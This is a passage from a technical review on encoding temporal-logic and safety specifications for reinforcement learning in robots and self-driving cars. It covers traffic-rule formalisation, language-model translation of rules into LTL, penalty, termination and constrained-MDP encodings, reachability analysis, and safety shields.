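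An ordinary automaton doesn't measure time, so it can't check whether the robot reached B within 30 seconds of A. Bozkurt and colleagues solve this for STL by adding a clock. Their automaton's memory is a list of stages, each with a clock reading.

Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced SpectRL in 2019 as a language designed for reinforcement learning. It builds tasks from four constructs: "achieve" a condition, do one task and then another (written with a semicolon), do one task "or" another, and do a task while "ensuring" a condition. The three-place task becomes *(achieve A; achieve B) ensuring not C*, which is much easier to read than the LTL version. A compiler turns this into a *task monitor*, which tracks which stage the robot has reached and how well it is satisfying the specification. As Kwon and colleagues note, the user has to supply a number for each test, such as the distance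 to A, whereas LTL needs only a label. SpectRL is also less general than LTL because it describes only tasks that finish, and so cannot express a recurring duty such as "whenever a passenger calls, eventually pick them up".

### What is missing for preferences

None of these languages has a good equivalent of "encourage". Suppose the race car should keep its steering angle below 10 degrees. Over five steps, one policy steers at 4, 6, 14, 7 and 5 degrees, and another steers at 14 degrees throughout. Both violate "always below 10 degrees", and both have a robustness of −4. "Eventually below 10 degrees" is no better, since a single step below 10 degrees satisfies it. "Encourage" would score the policies by the share of steps below 10 degrees, giving 80% and 0%.

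Plain temporal logic also can't express that one requirement matters more than another. "And" gives its parts equal importance, which can lead to dangerous behaviour when a program maximises robustness. Suppose the car exceeds the steering limit by 4 degrees and passes 0.2 m from the wall, 0.3 m too close. The robustness of the two requirements together is the lower of −4 and −0.3, so the steering determines it. If the car steers more gently, it might exceed the limit by only 1 degree but pass 0.05 m from the wall. The robustness improves from −4 to −1, although the car is closer to crashing.

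Extensions exist for both problems. Weighted versions of STL give the parts of a formula different importance, and rulebooks rank whole rules. But Mehdipour and colleagues found only a few driving studies that formally specify several competing objectives. Most of the work they reviewed specified only a safety condition.

### A traffic rule from prose to formula

According to *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on driving decisions by language models, a driver under German traffic law must generally leave enough room to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. To check this, a program needs to know how suddenly the other vehicle might brake, how fast the driver reacts, how hard the driver can brake, and which exceptions "generally" allows.

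Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, answer the first three questions with *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model they developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They consider a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a time t to respond, may even be accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes with at least a certain force until it stops. The minimum safe gap is

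d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the braking it guarantees, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop. The last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

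Suppose, for illustration, that both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with t = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 25 + 1 + 72.9 = 98.9 m to stop and the front car needs 39.1 m, so the safe gap is 59.8 m.

In the earlier car-following example, with equal brakes and no acceleration, the required gap was only 25 m at the same speed and response time. Allowing for the rear car's weaker brakes adds about 23 m, and allowing for acceleration during the response time adds another 11 m. Most of the gap therefore comes from assumptions about the two cars rather than their speed.

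Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked from German law to a formula in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They combined these into a more precise rule in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined the tests the rule needs, such as whether two vehicles share a lane, and finally they joined the tests into an MTL formula. With the names of the tests spelled out, the safe-distance rule is

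always ((same lane and other vehicle in front and not once[0,3] (other vehicle starts to cut in)) implies safe distance kept)

"Once" refers to the past, so the rule does not apply for three seconds after another vehicle starts to cut in. Without this exception, a car would break the law whenever another driver squeezed into the gap in front of it.

The following table shows what became of the words in the legal rule.

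| Wording of the rule | Meaning in the formula | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | It occupies one of the same lanes, and its rear bumper is beyond the car's front bumper | none needed |
| Suddenly brakes | The hardest braking by the other vehicle | 10.5 m/s² |
| Stop safely | The car's own hardest braking | 10 m/s² |
| (not mentioned) | Reaction time | 0.3 s |
| Generally | Always, except just after a cut-in | 3 s |

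The team's distance formula resembles the RSS formula without the acceleration terms. At 25 m/s it gives a safe gap of 31.25 − 29.76 + 7.5, or about 9 m. The illustrative RSS figures gave almost 60 m for the same two cars at the same speed. Both are reasonable readings of the same sentence of law, but the shorter gap assumes a fast-reacting machine with excellent brakes, while the longer one assumes a slower-reacting, more cautious machine.

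Maierhofer and colleagues chose all their values themselves, labelling them "user-defined". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because these values determine what each driver may assume about other drivers. If b_max is infinite, the most cautious setting, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 98.9 m.

Other legal terms needed thresholds. Maierhofer and colleagues define a car as being in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. It may pass slow traffic on its left at a "slightly higher speed", which they define as less than 20 km/h faster.

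The team checked its rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% kept the safe distance, even with thresholds that allow a 9 m gap at 90 km/h. About 78% obeyed the speed limits, and 37% obeyed all the rules the team tested together. A controller that had to "ensure" these rules would therefore drive quite differently from the traffic around it.

Most traffic rules apply at all times, so they suit temporal logic formulas that begin with "always". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) contrasts these rules with descriptions of dangerous situations for testing, such as a vehicle cutting in. These descriptions mainly use "eventually" and "until", because the event has to happen.

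Experts make mistakes in such formulas too. Maierhofer and colleagues define "unnecessary braking" with an "implies" where the sense requires "and", so the definition, read literally, counts every car that isn't braking as braking unnecessarily. Their program almost certainly didn't use it in that form, because 95% of the vehicles passed the rule. Theorem provers, programs that check each step of a mathematical argument, offer some protection. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used one to verify their translation of vague terms such as "safe distance" into precise conditions. Such a proof can show that a gap is long enough if the other car brakes at no more than 10.5 m/s², but not that 10.5 is the right number.

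### How well do language models translate rules?

Formalising rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. The best models now do it well for short instructions. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small translator that can run on a robot and compares it with two leading models. The translator builds formulas by picking answers to questions such as "which symbol goes here?" rather than writing them word by word, so its output always follows the grammar of linear temporal logic (LTL).

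| Test (share of correct translations) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with unfamiliar, nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Two formulas are equivalent if no run satisfies one and violates the other. For example, the run "B, then A, then B" satisfies the loose reading of "reach A, then B" but violates the strict one, so the two readings are not equivalent. The team checked equivalence with Spot, a program that works on automata. This is more reliable than comparing the text of the formulas, since two formulas can look different and mean the same thing.

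The nested sentences in the second test come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), whose benchmark starts with formulas. A program turned each formula into stilted English, such as "always p holds", and several language models reworded the result. People then checked whether the meaning had changed. Every sentence therefore has a reference formula, but few people would give a robot instructions like these.

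Smaller and older models often produce formulas that are grammatical but wrong. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. On the same test, GPT-4o reached 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%, even with five worked examples. In *LTLGuard* (2026), grammar constraints and other aids raised the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 10% to about 93%. The share with the correct meaning never exceeded 40%. These tests differ from those of Schön and colleagues, so comparing the percentages doesn't measure progress between models.

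#### Real traffic law

Statutes are much harder to translate into formal languages than commands to a robot. Saha and colleagues collected sections of Virginia's driving law that average 273 words, compared with 9 words per entry in an established benchmark, and had four language models translate both. All four translations agreed in meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25.0% of the laws.

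Their system, NeuroSTAR, uses the disagreements. It turns the competing formulas into automata and computes runs that one formula accepts and another rejects. A judging step compares these runs with the text of the law, and the models revise their formulas accordingly. The process repeats until the formulas converge or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

The final formulas met a necessary condition for correctness for 89 of the 106 laws that the team reviewed. The other 17 were wrong, and some of the 89 may also be wrong in ways the condition doesn't detect. Nobody had reference formulas for these laws, so the team couldn't check equivalence as Schön and colleagues did.

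Some older scores may also be too high. Saha and colleagues found that 76% of the test examples in one widely used benchmark appeared in its training data.

Two other studies translated German traffic rules into formal languages. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a 2024 system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into MTL with 72.9% accuracy. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic programming language. Human reviewers judged 15 translations correct when the prompt made the model first work out who does what and describe the scene, compared with 12 when the prompt used worked examples alone.

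Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so the model tended to mistranslate a rule like "stop until the light turns green" as a permanent prohibition. It also translated "safe distance" as a test called *safe_distance*, with no number attached. This translation is faithful to the law, but a car can't use it without a number. Zin and colleagues conclude that the numbers must come from outside sources, such as policy directives.

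#### Checking without a reference

A new rule has no reference formula, so its translation needs some other check, such as a second language model. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) studies translation into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. It uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge every translation that doesn't match the reference exactly, because a correct translation may use different names for the same things. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with people more than the other candidate judges did, but unlike Spot, it doesn't prove its verdicts.

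Zeng and colleagues use a stricter but narrower check. Their language model writes STL descriptions of dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. Each clause must name the vehicle it may change and the vehicles it may take into account. A *type checker*, a program that tests whether a formula obeys such rules, rejects any clause that lets the tested car respond before the other driver's dangerous manoeuvre has begun, and the language model then repairs the formula. This method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 kinds of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent. The type checker catches premature responses but not incorrect values, so it would accept a following time of either one second or two.

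## How can a condition that must always hold be built into training?

A program can check any trajectory against a formula such as *always clear of the wall*, but a learning algorithm needs something to optimise. Designers mainly use five encodings: a penalty, an early end to the episode, a limit on expected violations, a value based on the trajectory's worst moment, and a filter that corrects unsafe actions.

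### Penalties

The simplest encoding subtracts a fixed amount K from the reward at every step that violates the condition:

r′ = r − K·C

Here C is 1 if the state violates the condition and 0 otherwise. As the continuity axiom implies, no finite K rules out every risk. Ignoring discounting, the policy will take an extra chance p of one violation for any gain larger than p·K, so a penalty discourages violations but doesn't limit how many occur.

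Berducci and Grosu describe a harsher version for training on simulated trajectories. After a violation, the car enters a state it can never leave and receives the penalty at every later step. At γ = 0.99, these penalties add up to a finite total, 100 times a single penalty.

Legged robots need many such penalties. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with nine penalty terms, whose weights range from −5 for tilting the body to −0.00002 for the force on the feet. The force is squared, so a 500-newton landing on one foot still subtracts 5 points from the reward. But the weight alone doesn't show how hard the robot may land.

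Penalties can work if someone finds the right weights. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) compares several weighting schemes on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree B1. When trained on the main reward alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and its estimated probability of violating the limit was 0.85. After a search over many settings, one scheme with fixed penalty weights kept the robot within its limits throughout training. Two methods that recalculated the weights at every iteration also succeeded, but the other fixed-weight schemes failed.

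### Ending the episode

Instead of subtracting points, the training program can end the episode at the first violation, at step τ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^τ·r_τ

When the car crashes, it now loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, that loss is up to 100 points early in a long episode but at most 10 when ten steps remain, so this encoding deters late crashes less than early ones.

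Ending the episode when the car crashes can encourage crashes if the rewards are negative. Suppose the designer wants a fast lap and gives the car −1 for every step until it finishes. A car with 100 steps to go can expect about −63 if it drives on, but only −1 if it hits the wall immediately. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that rewards are never negative, which a designer can usually arrange by adding a constant to every reward.

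Ending the episode also works badly when there are many constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms on quantities such as motor torque, joint speed and the force on each foot. When any violation ended the episode, the policy never learned to walk. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint, so it gets no reward to learn from.

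Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), takes away only part of the future reward. For each constraint i, the program measures the excess cᵢ, the amount by which the robot is over the limit, and calculates

δ = the largest of pᵢ · min(1, cᵢ / mᵢ)

where mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent excess and pᵢ is the highest fraction that the constraint can take away. The program then multiplies all rewards from that step on by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn to recover.

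For example, suppose the robot exceeds its torque limit of 3 newton-metres by 0.5, the largest recent excess is 2, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is about 0.06. One such step reduces the robot's remaining reward by 6%, and ten in a row reduce it by nearly half.

The table shows the results for walking on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs. N-P3O is a constrained-learning method based on penalties.

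| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the episode | 0 | not applicable |
| CaT with pᵢ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The team then tested the policies on the real robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and get onto a platform as high as its own body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. In a variant, the team also wrote the task itself, following a commanded speed, as a constraint. The robot then climbed the stairs sideways more often and its overall success rate rose to 91%, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

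CaT normally switches off its constraints on walking style, such as keeping the body level, when the robot is on rough ground. A third variant enforced them everywhere, and success fell to 34% because a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting.

Chane-Sane and colleagues call a constraint "hard" if pᵢ is 1, but small violations still carry only a small penalty under the formula. For example, the limit on foot force is a hard constraint set at 50 newtons. If the largest recent violation exceeded that limit by 50 newtons, landing with a force of 51 newtons reduces the robot's future reward by only 2%.

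#### Later versions for other robots

CaT reacts only once the robot is over a limit. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, start taking reward away at 70% of the limit. They also set separate limits for the robot's upper and lower body, because the legs must react quickly to uneven ground while the arms and head should stay steady. Arm joints may accelerate at up to 20 rad/s², and leg joints at up to 600 rad/s².

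In simulation on flat ground, the commands to the upper body changed at an average rate of 0.65 with this method, compared with 1.63 for CaT and 1.72 for a policy trained with smoothness penalties. Without the early warning, this method's rate was 0.83, so most of its lead over CaT probably comes from the separate limits. For the lower body, the smoothness penalties did better than CaT, with a rate of 5.9 compared with 6.7.

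By the published formula, the robot already loses 37.5% of its future reward at every step when an arm joint is at 85% of its limit. This early warning is strong enough that, in practice, the limit is closer to 70% of the stated value.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with combining CaT with ordinary penalties. Suppose the reward includes −2 for high power use, and high power use also tends to violate a constraint. If the violation makes δ equal to 0.5, the program halves the penalty to −1, and at δ = 1 it removes the penalty entirely. The paper's solution is to write every such term as a reward that is never negative, for example from 0 for high power use up to 2 for low, so that a violation reduces the robot's reward instead of its penalty.

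They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity and on three kinds of terrain. Their policy never violated a hard constraint, and it spent as little as a tenth as much time violating soft constraints as a policy trained without constraints. The arm still came within about 3 cm of its target position on average.

### A limit on expected cost

With penalties and terminations, the designer chooses how much a violation costs and then finds out how often it happens. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) works the other way round. The designer chooses how much violation to accept, and the algorithm looks for the best policy within that limit:

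maximise V(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ d

V(π) is the expected return of policy π. V_C(π) is its expected cost, which is the average over episodes of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … . Berducci and Grosu give each safety condition its own cost and limit. The cost is 1 when the condition is violated and 0 otherwise. They end the episode at the first violation, so each episode has at most one.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training:

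1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate V and V_C from the batch.
3. Change the policy a little in the direction that increases V − λ·V_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λC.
4. Change the multiplier to λ + η·(V_C − d), or to 0 if the result is negative. The step size η is a small positive number that the designer chooses.
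5. Return to step 1.

For example, let d = 0.01, λ = 20 and η = 10. If the batch has an average cost of 0.04, the multiplier λ rises to 20.3. If the average cost later falls to 0.004, λ drops by 0.06. The penalty rises when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often.

Solving a CMDP this way still means training on a penalty, but the algorithm finds the penalty's size. Only the *average* cost is guaranteed to be within the limit, and only if training converges. The policy may exceed the limit many times before then. Chane-Sane and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods are often unstable because they depend heavily on settings such as the step size.

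#### Late crashes hardly count

Berducci and Grosu suggest reading the expected cost as a failure probability discounted over time, which makes d easier to choose. But the discount greatly changes what d means, because a crash at step t adds only γᵗ to the cost. The table below shows how often a car may crash at a given step if it never crashes at any other, with γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and ten steps a second.

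| Step of the crash | Time into the episode | Cost of the crash | Episodes that may end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.37 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 20 s | 0.13 | 7.5% |
| 459 | 46 s | just under 0.01 | 100% |

A designer who sets d = 0.01 probably has a 1% crash rate in mind, but the limit permits a rate above 7% for crashes at step 200, and after 46 seconds it permits a crash in every episode. A policy can also reduce its cost by delaying a crash instead of preventing it. Delaying the car's collision with the wall from step 100 to step 200 reduces the cost by almost two thirds.

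For episodes of fixed maximum length, the simplest fix is to leave the costs undiscounted. Since the episode ends at the first violation, the expected cost then equals the probability of a violation. This makes learning harder, because the algorithm has to trace crashes back to actions taken long before. The designer can instead keep the discount and lower d to 0.00134, which guarantees a crash rate of at most 1% over the first 200 steps. But that limit allows a crash at the start in only 0.13% of episodes, which may be stricter than necessary.

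#### Checking a policy before using it

The Lagrangian method can still produce a bad policy during training, which matters if training takes place on a real machine. Berducci and Grosu therefore check every new policy before running it. They take episodes recorded with the old policy and give more weight to those whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose. From these they estimate the new policy's cost and an upper bound on it that should hold with 95% confidence. The new policy replaces the old one only if this bound is no higher than the accepted cost.

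They tried this on a simple version of the cart-pole task, in which the cart must stay near a target and keep the pole balanced for 200 steps. With a well-chosen learning rate, an ordinary algorithm without the check learned faster. With a learning rate ten times as high, the ordinary algorithm's safety cost swung wildly, while the checked version improved steadily.

The check only guarantees, with the stated confidence, that a new policy is at least as safe as the last. It doesn't make the first policy safe, and in this experiment the first policy acted at random. The reweighting also becomes unreliable over long episodes. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 actions, the episode gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. Berducci and Grosu's algorithm then keeps the old policy because it can't confirm an improvement with enough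 confidence.

### Average cost, probability and every state

A limit on expected cost is different from a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose that episodes continue after a violation and that each step over a robot's torque limit has a cost of 1. In 100 episodes, one policy exceeds the torque limit for a single step in ten of them, and another exceeds it for ten steps in one episode. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per episode, but the first policy violates the limit in 10% of episodes and the second in 1%. Neither meets the requirement that the robot stay within the limit in every episode.

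The Solo-12 results measure something different, the share of time in violation. The robot's policy runs 50 times a second, so 0.5% of a ten-second run is two or three steps. The violations could be spread over all the runs or concentrated in a few.

In principle, setting d = 0 makes a CMDP's constraint apply to every state, because the average cost can be zero only if there are no violations. But then each crash raises the multiplier and crash-free batches never lower it, so the penalty can grow until the car does nothing but avoid risk.

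Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle a limit on probability. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves that the probability of reaching a target without a violation can be written exactly as an ordinary sum of rewards. In the simplest case, the car gets 1 point when it arrives safely, the episode ends there or at a crash, and γ is 1. The expected return is then the probability of a safe arrival.

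Discounting does less harm in this form because it makes the policy look worse than it is. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value that rewards only the first safe arrival, and rewards it less the later it comes. At a discount of 0.99, an arrival at step 200 counts as 0.13, the same as a crash at that step in the CMDP. A value of 0.5 therefore means that the probability of arriving safely is at least 50%, whereas a discounted expected cost of 0.01 in the CMDP can correspond to a much higher crash rate.

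### The worst moment instead of the sum

All the encodings so far add things up over time. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, instead scores a trajectory by its worst moment. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to a line that the car must not cross. The value of a state is the best worst-case margin that any policy can achieve from there:

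V(s) = max over policies of the smallest h(s_t) at any later time t, including now

V(s) is the robustness of "always h ≥ 0" under the best possible driving. If it is positive, some policy can keep the car safe forever, and if it is negative, the car will cross the line whatever it does.

For example, a car driving straight towards the line at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. If the line is 0.8 m away and there is no room to steer, h is 0.8 but V is −0.2. The car hasn't crossed the line yet, but it will stop 20 cm past it. V therefore gives the earlier boundary that was missing in the car-following example.

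*CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Programs traditionally solve this on a grid of states. With 100 points for each of the race car's five state variables, the grid would have ten billion points. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to learn the value from experience instead.

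The obstacle is that the equation can have many solutions. Take a parked car 2 m from the line. Its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation becomes V = min{2, V}. The right answer is 2, but 0 and −5 also satisfy it, and a learning algorithm that starts with a wrong guess may never correct it. Fisac and colleagues added a discount. With positive numbers meaning safe, the equation becomes

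V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }

For the parked car, 2 is now the only solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid safety, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin. Fisac and colleagues compared learned values with exact solutions, then turned to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies work on the same kind of discounted equation to driving.

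#### When the discount gives the wrong sign

With γ below 1, a state can look safe even when a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the car has a margin of 1 m now but will be 5 cm over the line from the next step on, whatever it does. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.055, which is positive. At γ = 0.99, it is about −0.04, which has the correct sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the value in this way, and proposes an equation that avoids it.

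Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, instead of mixing present and future margins, so a negative margin stays negative. In the example, the worst margin becomes 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.045. They proved that the sign is exact for every discount rate, even against the worst disturbance that the model allows. But the proof is for systems with known equations of motion, and they tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables.

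#### Reaching a goal as well

A car that only maximises its worst margin has no reason to leave a safe parking spot, so researchers have extended the value to include a goal. Let g(s) be positive when the car is at the goal. The *reach-avoid* value is

V(s) = max over t of min{ g(s_t), the smallest h up to time t }

for the best policy. It corresponds to "stay safe until you reach the goal", and it promises nothing after the car arrives. An aircraft could fly through its target area at an angle from which it can't avoid the ground.

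Li and colleagues therefore also solve a stabilise-avoid problem, in which the system must remain safe forever and settle inside the goal. This is close to "conquer", while reach-avoid is close to "achieve". Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, treat a case in between, in which the system must reach the goal at some point and stay safe forever, but may leave the goal again. They prove that this problem splits into two simpler ones, a pure safety problem and a reach-avoid problem in which an arrival counts only if the system can stay safe from there on. Their algorithm learns the values for both together.

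They compared their algorithm with ten others, including several Lagrangian methods, on several simulated tasks, using 1,000 test trajectories in each. The tasks included controlling a hopping robot and an F-16 aircraft. Their algorithm came first or second in every task. Most of the other methods often either reached the goal or stayed safe, but few did both in the harder tasks.

The proof assumes that each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the algorithm averages over them, and an average margin can be misleading. If a manoeuvre leaves a margin of 1 m nine times out of ten and ends 1 m over the line the other time, the average margin is +0.8 m despite a 10% crash rate. Sharpless and colleagues say that guarantees for random dynamics need more work. When they added random disturbances to a simulated running robot, their method still clearly outperformed the others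 on the reach-and-stay-safe task at moderate levels, but at the highest level all the methods did equally badly.

### Shields and barrier functions

A *shield* is a program that sits between the policy and the motors and corrects unsafe actions. It can use the worst-margin value V directly, letting an action pass if V remains positive in the next state and otherwise replacing it with the action that has the highest V.

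A *control barrier function* is another way to build a shield. It is a margin h(s) that must not fall too quickly:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The designer chooses the positive number α. Suppose a robot can set its speed instantly and is heading for a line it must not cross. With α = 2 per second, it may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away, but only at up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away. It slows down as it approaches and never crosses. For a car that needs room to brake, h must be the distance to the line minus the stopping distance. Otherwise the condition may require harder braking than the car is capable of.

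Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, combined such a shield with a learned policy. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and a solver finds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to visit several places without leaving a channel, while two obstacles moved nearby.

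With the shield, the robot never left the channel, even during training. Without it, the robot left the channel at first and only gradually learned not to. The shield was always on in the final tests, and policies trained with it succeeded more often. Policies trained without it had sometimes relied on leaving the channel to get past an obstacle, so they got stuck at the edge when the shield stopped them.

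Li and Belta's shield couldn't prevent collisions with moving obstacles because they gave it the robot's equations of motion but no model of the obstacles. A simple planner that used the shield without a learned policy collided with them. The robot learned to keep its distance from the obstacles only through the reward, and policies trained without the shield kept farther away because they could leave the channel.

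### What if the model is wrong?

A shield's safety guarantee depends on how accurately it models the machine. Suppose the car's shield is designed for braking at 2 m/s², but a dusty floor reduces the actual rate to 1.5 m/s². From 2 m/s, the car now needs 1.33 m to stop instead of 1 m. If the shield starts braking 1 m before the line, the car stops about a third of a metre past it.

One reply is that a rough model is enough if the shield allows for its errors. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues build a reachability-based safety layer that works with approximate knowledge of the system and with any learning algorithm. Allowing for errors makes the shield more cautious, so one that is always set for the dusty floor brakes a third of a metre too early on a clean one.

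Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, reduce this drawback by starting with a cautious set of safe states and updating it as the robot learns how it actually moves. The limits are still tight at the start, and the method depends on a safe policy learned in simulation.

A shield can also work without an explicit model by using a worst-margin value learned from experience, but that value may be wrong. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that estimating this value well takes many samples, which are hard to collect safely on a real machine. Neural networks may also forget what they learned earlier.

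Another option is to measure how wrong the model usually is. Beirami and Islam (2026) did this in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, for a policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. The requirement, written in signal temporal logic, was to keep the airspeed within 5% of a set value throughout the last ten seconds of a one-minute run. They trained the policy on an ordinary reward and enforced the requirement only while the aircraft was flying.

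Their shield predicts the next airspeed with a linear equation. They compared its predictions with recorded flights and found the error bound that 70% of them stayed within, a technique called *conformal prediction*. At each step, the shield predicts six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead and searches for a throttle setting that satisfies the formula even at the worst airspeed within the error range. If there is none, it picks the setting with the highest robustness.

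They compared this conformal shield with the policy alone and with a simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change. Each controller flew 20 runs in each of four scenarios, with requirements that became stricter as the disturbances grew.

| Scenario | Policy alone | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, within 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild, within 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
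| Moderate, within 3% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong, within 2% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest scenario, the conformal shield satisfied the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 for the simple shield and 12 for the policy alone. The conformal shield's improvement over the policy alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few runs, the difference between the two shields could be. The shields also made the aircraft slower to respond. After a change in the set speed under normal conditions, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the policy alone, 4.7 with the simple shield and 6.3 with the conformal shield.

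Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee, but the 95% is a measured success rate that doesn't follow from the theory. The error range covers only 70% of single-step predictions, and only if the errors in flight resemble those in the recordings. The strong scenario changed the aerodynamics, so the errors in flight were probably different. Conformal prediction can allow for such changes by widening the range, if the designer can say in advance how large the changes might be. The simulation also tracked only airspeed and engine power, and held everything else about the aircraft fixed. Beirami and Islam expect the calculations could become much slower for systems with more state variables.

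## How can a goal become a reward that a policy can learn from?

A goal is harder to learn than a safety condition because an untrained controller almost never reaches the goal, while its repeated violations of the safety condition affect training from the first episode.

The most basic encoding gives a reward of 1 on the step that reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, note that this reward is simple and fits many tasks, but learning from it takes many samples.

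Suppose a robot starts at the closed end of a corridor, and an untrained policy moves it one square forwards or backwards at random. The robot needs about 100 steps on average to reach a goal ten squares away, and about 10,000 steps for a goal a hundred squares away. If a wrong move ends the episode, as when a car hits a wall, every move has to be right, which happens in about one episode in a thousand for ten squares and practically never for a hundred. Until the robot first reaches the goal, every episode has a return of 0, so the algorithm can't learn which actions are better.

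Learning is slow even after the first success. The simplest algorithms update their estimates one step at a time, so the first success raises the estimate only for the last action before the goal.

### Paying for progress without changing the task

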